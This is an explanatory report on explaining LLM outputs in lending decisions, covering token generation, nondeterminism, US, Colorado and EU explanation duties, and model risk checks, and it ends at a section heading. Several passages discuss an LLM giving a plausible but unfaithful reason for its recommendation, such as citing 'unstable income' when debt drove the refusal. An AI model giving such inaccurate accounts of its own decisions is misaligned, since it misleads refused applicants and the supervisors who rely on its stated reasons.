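# Explaining the outputs of generative models in regulated decisions, and detecting deceptive ones

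## How a generative model reaches an output, and why the output is hard to explain

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other content after training on a very large body of examples. Most of the models covered here are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text. Banks, insurers and other regulated firms now use LLMs in work that leads to decisions about people, such as whether to lend, what premium to charge or whether to pay a claim. Public authorities called supervisors oversee these firms. The firms also often have to give customers, including applicants they turn down, a reason for an unfavourable decision.

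LLMs make it harder to give an honest reason for a decision. A model can produce a fluent justification for almost any decision, and nobody can yet fully trace how it produced either the decision or the justification. Some researchers therefore work on explaining outputs, and others on detecting outputs that are false, misleading or deceptive. The two problems overlap because a model's explanation of its own decision is also an output and may be false.

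### A loan application

In an invented case, an applicant asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The file holds six months of bank statements and a letter in which the applicant describes leaving a salaried job for contract work. An LLM reads the file and writes a one-page memo advising the loan officer to refuse because of "unstable income". The officer agrees and refuses the loan. The statements do show uneven income, but the file also shows high debt repayments, at 45% of monthly income, and one late credit card payment. Any of these could justify a refusal, which leaves open whether the uneven income caused this one.

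A refusal is easy to explain when the decision comes from a points-based credit score. Suppose the bank had used a 100-point scorecard, with up to 40 points for steady income, 40 for low debt and 20 for a clean payment record, and had approved loans at 60. The applicant gets 25, 10 and 12, for a total of 47, losing 15 points for income, 30 for debt and 8 for a late payment. The bank can tell the applicant that debt lowered the score most, and that 13 more points for debt alone would have been enough for approval. This explanation gives the actual cause of the refusal, because the bank made the decision by adding up these points.

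The memo is plausible. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*, published by the news site PYMNTS in October 2026, reported that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026), a case study of a global bank by the consultancy EY, describes a more clerical use. Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, found the lenders' examples of generative AI "more practical than transformational". Few firms let the software act alone, which is consistent with a loan officer still signing the refusal. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on a UK survey, 80% of the financial firms that responded had deployed AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps), but only 2% gave them much autonomy.

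### From the file to the memo

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the applicant's file into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer recomputes each token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, so by the upper layers the numbers for one salary payment may also reflect how long ago the previous payment came. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are different for every file.

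The parameters, by contrast, stay the same from one file to the next. These numbers determine what each layer does with its input. The developer sets them in training by having the model predict the next token across a very large amount of text and adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. The developer then trains the model further to give answers that people find useful.

After the last layer the model has a score for every token that could come next. A formula, which *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives in its standard form, turns the scores into probabilities:

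probability of token *i* = exp(*y<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*y<sub>j</sub>* / *T*) over all tokens *j*

Here *y* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. Suppose the memo so far reads "I recommend that the bank", and the only possible next tokens are "refuse" with a score of 2, "approve" with 1.5 and "defer" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.5, they are 72%, 27% and 1%. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Above zero, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

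Many models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This passage, sometimes long, becomes part of the text the model uses to generate later tokens. It can improve the answer, but researchers have good grounds to doubt whether it gives the answer's real causes.

The model generates the reason in the memo through the same loop as the recommendation. If the memo opens by recommending refusal, the model then produces "unstable income" as a likely continuation of a refusal memo. No separate component looks up why the model recommended refusal and reports it.

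### Explainability and interpretability

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, distinguishes explainability from interpretability. Explainability is the extent to which a human can get an explanation of a model's output, such as why it recommended refusing an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. An interpretable model is also explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable, because people can give reasons for a model's behaviour without understanding its inner workings, much as they do for each other's behaviour.

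Usage of these terms is not settled. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns them the other way round, using explainability for the "how" and interpretability for the "why" and its meaning to the user. Definitions of explainability also differ. US banking agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's definition concerns whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. A supplier could satisfy the banking agencies' definition with a technical document that no applicant could read, so it helps to check which definition a contract or policy uses. The BIS definitions apply from here on.

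Both properties come in degrees. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may well have to accept "to a certain extent" as the answer, and how much explainability is enough depends on who is asking and why.

A local explanation covers one output, such as what in this file led to this refusal. A global explanation covers general behaviour, such as how the system treats people with irregular incomes. Neither can be inferred from the other. The model might mark down contract workers as a rule and yet have refused this applicant because of the debt. Or it might treat contract workers fairly on average and have misjudged this applicant because of one odd sentence in the letter. The scorecard provides both explanations on a single sheet, since the points table is the general behaviour and the applicant's row is the individual case, whereas with an LLM each needs its own investigation.

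### Free text and billions of parameters

A scorecard uses a fixed list of inputs chosen by the bank, and nothing else in the file can affect the result. The LLM takes in the whole file, including each payee, each date, and the spelling and tone of the letter. Before anyone can say which factor mattered, someone has to decide what counts as a factor. For example, "income" could mean the salary lines, the gaps between them, or the applicant's own remark about leaving a job. The output is also free text, so "unstable income" in one memo and "limited employment history" in another may or may not reflect the same assessment. There are often no ready-made correct answers to test the model against, a difficulty that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, citing Singapore's financial authority, note for newer uses of generative models.

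The size of the calculation also makes the output hard to explain. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. That many would be manageable if each had a separate effect, but they interact. On the scorecard, a late payment takes 8 points off the score whoever the applicant is. In an LLM, the effect of the late payment can depend on the debt, the letter's explanation of the late payment, and where in the file it appears. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep neural network's output to combinations of its inputs. That is a strong claim, since methods for scoring the inputs do exist, but these methods produce approximations whose accuracy is in question.

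*How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* compares a conventional bank model to a mechanical watch. Its author, Michael Hsu, ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees US national banks, until February 2025. He writes that when a conventional model fails, risk managers can take it apart, find the faulty piece, such as a wrong trading position or a badly set parameter, and fix it. They cannot yet do this with LLMs.

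Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A bank that uses such a model can inspect every parameter and still be unable to say why the memo gave income as the reason, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to explaining the output.

### Different answers to the same file

The scorecard gives 47 every time it is run on the same inputs, including in court, but an LLM may give different outputs for the same prompt. Part of the reason is sampling, which a user can in principle switch off by setting the temperature to zero. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that generation at that setting "is, or should be, deterministic".

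In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model was asked for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting, with the same prompt each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and they diverged further after that.

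The cause is rounding. Computers hold numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server that runs an LLM handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, which shifts the scores very slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, the shift is enough to swap them, and the texts differ from that point on. So the wording of the applicant's memo can depend on how busy the supplier's servers were when it was generated. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips also affect the output, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference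 in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Thinking Machines also fixed the problem by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical, but a test job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 seconds on the improved version of the new routines. Suppliers therefore accept variation at temperature zero to keep costs down, and a bank could in theory pay for identical outputs.

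*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025), the best-known test with financial tasks, ran five models at temperature zero on jobs such as answering questions about company filings, 16 times per condition. Two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave identical output every time. A 120-billion-parameter model did so in 12.5% of runs, with a confidence interval from 3.5% to 36%. Khatchadourian and Franco infer that large models are unfit for tasks where auditors need repeatable output. That inference looks too strong. Thinking Machines got perfect repetition from a model nearly twice that size once its serving software was corrected, so size cannot be the root cause. Sixteen runs is a small sample, and Khatchadourian and Franco work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models that scored perfectly. Their test also counts any change of wording as a failure, which is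 a stricter standard than most lending decisions need.

In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, on 32 constructed cases from credit, trading and other areas of finance, for a total of 960 runs. In one run, the model departed from its usual decision and turned a clear credit approval into a referral, giving a reasonable argument about a single late payment. Han takes this as proof that a model may not repeat its decision on the same case, and rightly does not use it to estimate how often decisions change.

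Harder judgements seem to vary more between runs. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice, under nominally identical conditions, which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but 94 individual records (8.3%) got a different decision. This was not a lending task, but the pattern should worry a lender, because a bank that monitored only its approval rate would see little change even if one applicant in twelve got a different decision.

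The stated reasons appear to be less stable than the decisions. Han checked whether repeated runs of another commercial model cited the same figures and mentioned the same possible actions, ignoring wording and order. They did in only 8 of the 32 cases. The check is crude because it cannot tell which quantity a figure belongs to, and a run that adds one harmless number fails it. Still, this variation may be more awkward than varying decisions for a bank that has to give a reason. The model could refuse the same file twice, citing income on one run and debt on the next, and monitoring only the decisions would show no inconsistency.

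### Training data, updates and chains of calls

A bank builds a scorecard from loan records and can go back to them to show why debt carries 40 points. An LLM is trained on text comparable in scale to the internet, and developers often keep both the data and the training process private. If the model treats contract work as a warning sign, nobody at the bank can find out whether that came from sound research on defaults, decades-old advice columns or later rounds of training, even if the model's parameters are published.

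Suppliers also replace their models. Han ran the 32 finance cases on four successive releases of Claude Opus spread over 185 days, with the same instructions each time. The second release gave the same verdicts as the first. After that, the match rate fell to 0.906 (29 of 32 cases). Every changed verdict became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold", and different cases changed on the third and fourth releases. Three cases is a small number, and the newer verdicts may well be better, but a bank that had changed nothing itself would no longer be able to reproduce all its earlier verdicts.

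It can also lose the means of checking. Anthropic, which makes Claude, stopped accepting a temperature setting for Claude Opus 5, so a request for temperature zero now returns an error. Updates are an old problem in credit modelling. In another of Han's experiments, a routine refresh of a conventional credit model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the threshold. But a bank with its own model can keep a copy of the old version, whereas the supplier of a hosted LLM decides how long the old version stays available.

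Finally, a bank usually builds a system that fetches documents, passes text through several prompts and uses other software, rather than making a single call to an LLM. In the loan case, one call might summarise the statements, a second assess the risk and a third write the memo. If the summary leaves out the letter's line about a new twelve-month contract, that line won't be in the input to the third call, and any explanation based on that input won't reveal the omission.

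Han states the general point with information theory. Let *C* be the original case, *S*<sub>1</sub> the output of the first step and *Y* the final decision, and let *I* measure how much one of these reveals about another. If each step sees only the output of the step before, then

*I*(*C*; *Y*) ≤ *η*<sub>2</sub> × *η*<sub>3</sub> × … × *η<sub>N</sub>* × *I*(*C*; *S*<sub>1</sub>)

where each *η* is a number between 0 and 1 for one later step. Multiplying by such numbers can never increase the total, so a later step cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. In the accompanying experiment Han compared a single call with a ten-agent arrangement of the same small model, at temperature zero. Each arrangement repeated its own usual verdicts perfectly. They agreed with each other on 16 of the 32 cases. The way a bank wires up its calls can thus act as an unwritten lending policy.

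There is still a case for chains. Han used a three-billion-parameter model, far weaker than anything a large bank would choose, and most of the agents never saw the file, whereas a bank can pass the original documents to every step. Hsu favours breaking a task into a sequence of short fixed prompts, and gives a ten-step example for money-laundering checks, because staff can inspect each intermediate result and correct the prompt that went wrong. If the bank keeps records of these results, they may make up for the information lost along the chain.

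### What is hard for a supervisor and what is hard for a customer

A supervisor mostly needs global explanations, which show how the system behaves across thousands of applicants, whether it disadvantages some of them and what happens in an economic downturn. These explanations require testing and documents about the model, which usually belongs to an outside supplier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that firms generally lack the money and computing power to develop their own LLMs, and that suppliers may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or what went into its training. When the supervisor questions a bank, the bank therefore passes on what the supplier chose to disclose.

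The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Among those using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank attributes the shortfall largely to third-party models. These answers are self-assessments and cover all kinds of AI, most of it simpler than an LLM. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, made up 17% of the uses. It is unclear what "complete understanding" of an LLM could mean at present, even for the company that trained it.

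The two authorities repeated the survey in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). According to 凤凰网, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. About 100 firms completed the survey. The 24% figure suggests that banks will often be unable to explain bought-in systems, which include most LLMs, when a supervisor asks. It does not show that understanding has fallen since 2024, because the question was different.

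A customer needs a plain explanation of one decision, including what would have changed it, rather than an account of the model's average behaviour or its layers. Such an explanation is limited partly by how much people can follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a claim by Candelon and colleagues (2023), based on cognitive load theory, that humans can follow only up to about seven rules. The exact number matters little, since even seventy rules would be very few compared with billions of parameters. Any explanation a customer can use will leave out nearly all of the computation, however open the supplier and however good the science, so it matters whether the few factors it includes are the ones that drove the decision.

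An explanation good enough for one audience may therefore fail the other. A complete log of prompts, model versions and intermediate summaries would help an examiner greatly but would hardly help the applicant. The memo's phrase "unstable income" is easy to understand, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether the loan would have been approved with a steadier income or rejected anyway because of the debt.

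## What explanation a refused customer is owed

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its actual reasons, whether it used a person, a scorecard or an LLM. European Union law also entitles the applicant to an account of how the lender used their data, but some EU rights apply only if automation played a large enough part in the decision. In the loan case, some of the applicant's EU rights therefore depend on what the loan officer did before signing the memo.

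### The actual reasons, under US federal law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

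The official commentary on these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what caused an output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Regulation B in effect requires a faithful explanation. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It does not require the lender to say what would have led to approval.

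For a scorecard, the commentary accepts several ways of picking the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and another is to compare them with the average among all applicants. Suppose those who only just passed averaged 27 points for income, 19 for debt and 15 for payment record. The applicant in the loan case got 25, 10 and 12, which is 2, 9 and 3 points lower, so the notice would list debt first and payment record second. If the lender instead counted down from the maximum points, debt would still come first, but income would come second, because the applicant lost 15 points there and only 8 for the late payment. Even a scorecard's reasons therefore depend a little on the benchmark. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, or name one that the scorecard doesn't use.

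When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If a lender combines a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

The commentary does not mention LLMs, so the loan officer's conduct matters. If the officer read the statements and the letter and refused because of the debt, the bank can truthfully give debt as the reason and need not explain the model, whatever the memo said. If the officer read only the memo and signed it, the better reading is that the bank has to know what drove the model's recommendation, and at present it can't be sure. The duty concerns the factors the lender considered, which surely include the work of its software. The bank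 might argue that "unstable income" must be the reason because it was the one factor the officer reviewed, but that argument looks weak. It would let any lender turn an unexplained output into a lawful reason by adding a signature.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what it left in place

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that the CFPB would not accept the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand".

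A year later the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that lenders may not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms if it isn't the real reason. In one example close to the loan case, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. The reason "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender regards profession as a guide to future income. By the same logic, "unstable income" would probably fail if the real reason was that the applicant was a contract worker.

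The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, in a month when it revoked nearly 70 guidance documents. The duty did not change, because Circular 2023-03 was by its own terms a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements, and its strictest points came from Regulation B and the commentary. The commentary still requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even when an applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

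Lenders lost the worked examples about algorithms and may feel less pressure to comply. Morgan Lewis reports that the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. But state authorities and other federal agencies can enforce the same law, so a bank would be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to give vaguer reasons.

The agency then amended Regulation B itself on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July, according to KPMG. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists changes to other parts of the regulation but none to the statement of reasons. The largest change removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects strongly in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*,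 but its objection concerns discrimination law, not the notice a refused applicant receives.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a CFPB "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, which says that lenders using machine learning must still give specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services to mortgage lenders. The description matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 so closely that the number may be a mistake, and the 2026 circular is not safe to cite until its original text has been found. Regulation B requires such reasons whether or not the 2026 circular exists.

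### Accurate reasons and hidden proxies

An accurate reason can still conceal discrimination. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A proxy is a fact that a lender may use but that closely tracks one it may not. For example, a career break can be a proxy for sex because career breaks are more common among women. Barr has worried about opaque models since at least 2023, when ABA Banking Journal quoted him as saying that risks grow when a bank cannot adequately understand how data inform its credit decisions.

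In the loan case, "employment history" might be the true reason for the refusal, but the applicant still wouldn't learn whether the model marks down contract workers in a way that mainly hurts one sex or ethnic group. Finding that out requires comparing many applicants, and a notice covers only one. Since July, an unintended effect of this kind no longer breaches Regulation B, although deliberate discrimination still does.

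PYMNTS also notes that an applicant's rights depend on where the lender got a record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers insurers, landlords and employers, a lender must name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a refusal. If the bank learned of the late card payment from a credit bureau, it would have to name the bureau, but not if it found the payment in statements the applicant sent in. Even if it named the bureau, the bank would still have to say under ECOA that it refused the loan because of the late payment, if that was the reason.

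### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Neither federal law requires a bank to reveal that it used an LLM. A Colorado law, SB 26-189, will require this from 1 January 2027. It replaces an earlier AI act, which Colorado never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers technology that processes personal data and helps make decisions about lending, insurance, jobs, housing and other important matters.

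*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main duties. A firm must tell people beforehand that it uses automated decision technology. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must describe the decision in plain terms, state the technology's role, and explain how to ask for more information or a "meaningful human review". People can also have incorrect personal data corrected. The applicant in the loan case would therefore learn that an LLM had written a memo recommending refusal, and could ask a person to review the file.

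These duties apply when the technology "materially influences" a decision, which includes scoring, ranking or recommending if the effect is more than trivial. The state's Department of Law first proposed a lower and a higher threshold for how large the effect must be. Its October 2026 draft then included a presumption of material influence. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that this presumption should be narrowed to match the statute. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

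By early December the Department had adopted its rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a firm may decline a request for human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Until 2030, a firm generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A bank that sends honest but vague explanations may therefore face little risk of enforcement in Colorado for some time.

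### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see how organisations use their data. When a decision is automated, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained.

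The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the case and its aftermath, recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information firm, had rated her credit standing too low. She asked how the firm had reached its assessment and did not get an adequate answer.

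The Court held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and must enable her to challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the computation would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

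The bank could meet this standard for the scorecard by giving the applicant's points and the 13-point shortfall. It could easily say which data it used for the LLM memo, since the model received the whole file, but it would struggle to say how the model used them. The best it could offer is probably a counterfactual, for example that the memo recommends approval when debt repayments fall from 45% to 30% of income. The bank can test this by editing the file and running the model again, although one changed answer proves little if the model sometimes gives different answers for an identical file.

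The judgment also requires a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This procedure suits a credit bureau that knows its formula. A bank that rents an LLM could hand over its prompts and records, but it has no readable formula.

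The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) is one of two newer laws that add to the GDPR. Under Article 18(8), which has applied since 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of its creditworthiness assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also ask for human intervention, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Read literally, the reference to risks might oblige a bank to warn the applicant that a second run of the model could produce a different reason.

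Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The person affected can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The original Act applied this article from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in 2026, so firms should check the start date in the consolidated text.

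### Which duties the signed memo triggers

Each of these laws has its own test for when a customer gets an explanation, and a loan officer's signature affects some of these tests more than others.

| Law | When the duty applies | Does it apply to the signed memo? |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender refuses credit | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The decision is "solely" automated | Only if the memo in effect decided the matter |
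| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The firm decides "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, with a significant adverse effect | Probably, once in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The technology "materially influences" the decision | Probably, from January 2027 |

The rule on "solely" automated decisions can apply even when a human signs the refusal. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that the bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role in granting credit. The same reasoning could extend to a memo written by a bank's own LLM. If the bank's officers followed 498 of the last 500 memos and spent two minutes on each, it would be hard to argue that the officers were deciding.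 A high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, since a careful officer would also agree with a good memo, so a supervisor would want to know whether the officers had opened the files.

The Consumer Credit Directive does not require this inquiry. Łukasz Górski, a legal scholar whose work SmarterArticles discusses, points out that automated processing need only be involved in the decision. That would cover an LLM that only summarised the bank statements for an officer who then made up their own mind. The directive is therefore likely to matter more than the GDPR for ordinary consumer loans in the EU, at least where a human signs off on the decision.

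Article 86 falls between the two. The memo recommended refusal and the officer agreed, so the decision seems to have been made "on the basis of" the memo. But the applicant must also consider that the refusal adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights, and a lender might dispute that refusing a $15,000 loan does so. The required explanation is also less demanding for the bank. It could say that an LLM wrote a recommendation, that an officer reviewed it, and that income and debt were the main elements of the decision. None of this requires tracing what happened inside the model.

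In Colorado, a memo that recommends refusal looks like a clear case of influence. The one doubt is over exceptions, because 葉 reports that the law's definition leaves out calculators, databases and certain natural-language tools. An LLM that judges loan files is very different from a calculator, but a bank's lawyers will look closely at whether the exceptions cover it.

### Whether technical explanations can meet these duties

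In several legal and technical papers from 2026, researchers doubt that current methods can supply what European law requires. SmarterArticles summarises three lines of criticism. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed academic attempts to connect the law with explainable AI and found that most fail. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argue that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

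In the loan case, for example, suppose the late card payment belonged to someone else with a similar name. A method that scores each part of the file might correctly show that the late payment counted against the applicant. But the score describes only how the model behaved, so it would not reveal that the payment was someone else's.

But an applicant who reads that a late payment led to the refusal, and who has never paid late, can object at once. The Court of Justice required an explanation that lets a person challenge the decision, and that person can bring facts the model never had. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't identify any error, provided it names the right facts. The applicant can pursue the objection through the right to human review in the Consumer Credit Directive or the right to correction in Colorado. The applicant's ability to object seems the best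 answer to the critics, and it works well for mistakes of fact.

An explanation is less useful for challenging mistakes of judgement. An applicant who learns that the model marked them down for contract work cannot show that it gives contract work too much weight, because only the bank has data on how other contract workers repaid their loans.

A bank could also use the LLM only to extract figures from the file and have a scorecard make the decision. The bank could then give exact reasons and a reliable counterfactual, and an applicant could check the extracted figures against their own statements. But the bank would lose the other information the LLM used from the letter, such as the new twelve-month contract, and that information is presumably why it wanted an LLM.

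If the bank keeps the memo, the answer to the critics holds only when the stated reason is faithful. If debt drove the recommendation but the notice gives "unstable income" as the reason, the applicant has no false fact to dispute, since their income was uneven. They might spend a year finding salaried work, apply again with the same debts, and be refused again.

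## What supervisors expect firms to be able to explain

A supervisor can ask a bank how it knows that the reason it gave a refused applicant was the real one, which the applicant has no way to check. Banks and insurers prepare for such questions through model risk management, their rules for building, checking, documenting and monitoring models. These rules are based on the assumption that somebody at the firm understands the model, which is reasonable for a scorecard but doubtful for an LLM. US banking agencies took generative models out of their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. Authorities elsewhere mostly ask for more explanation when a decision matters more.

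### The checks, applied to the loan memo

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from relying on models, for example by basing decisions on their output. How closely a bank should check a model depends partly on how much business relies on it. If the memo-writing LLM advises on 20,000 loans a year of $15,000 each, it influences $300 million of lending a year, so the bank could hardly call it immaterial. The guidance doesn't cover generative models, but a bank that has to control one would naturally start with the same checks.

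**Conceptual soundness** concerns whether a model's design makes sense. A validator can check the scorecard's points against the bank's loan records. For the memo, the validator can review the bank's choices, such as the prompt and the documents given to the LLM. But no design paper justifies the weight the LLM gives to contract work, because that weight came from training and nobody chose it. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. The validator could run the LLM and the scorecard on 1,000 old files. If they disagreed on 120, those files would be worth reading, but the disagreements wouldn't prove that either model was right.

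**Documentation** depends on someone being able to write down how the model works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that guidelines usually ask for the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. The bank can record the prompt, the model version and the test results. But under "logic" it could only describe how LLMs work in general, and that description would be the same if the model had recommended approval.

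**Independent validation** means testing by people who did not build the model. Validators are presumed to see what the builders saw, but when a bank rents an LLM, its own developers haven't seen inside the model either. The validator can still use sensitivity analysis, which means changing one fact and running the model again. Testing debt repayments at 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% of income takes 80 runs, because the output varies and each level needs 20 runs. To see how debt interacts with three income patterns, with and without the late payment, the validator needs 24 versions of the file and 480 runs. That is feasible, but it covers only three factors for one applicant and doesn't test the letter.

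**Outcomes analysis**, which the guidance treats as part of validation, compares a model's outputs with later events. The bank can see whether the borrowers it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, a limitation that scorecards share. No later event will show whether "unstable income" caused the memo's recommendation, so outcomes analysis can't test the memo's stated reason. With enough files, the validator could collect decent evidence that the memos' recommendations are good and still have no evidence that their stated reasons are the true ones.

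**Monitoring** depends on the firm noticing when the model changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model. An edited prompt might count, and a supplier's update surely should. Han tested four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days, so a bank that validated each release from scratch would do so about every two months.

**Effective challenge** is critical analysis by objective experts who have the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. It works best when they can see the reasoning they are challenging. A critic of the scorecard can object that 40 points for debt is too many, and its developer can answer with data. A loan officer can challenge the facts in the memo by pointing to the twelve-month contract it omits. But to challenge how the model treats contract workers in general, the bank must first find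 out how it treats them.

### The US guidance before and after April 2026

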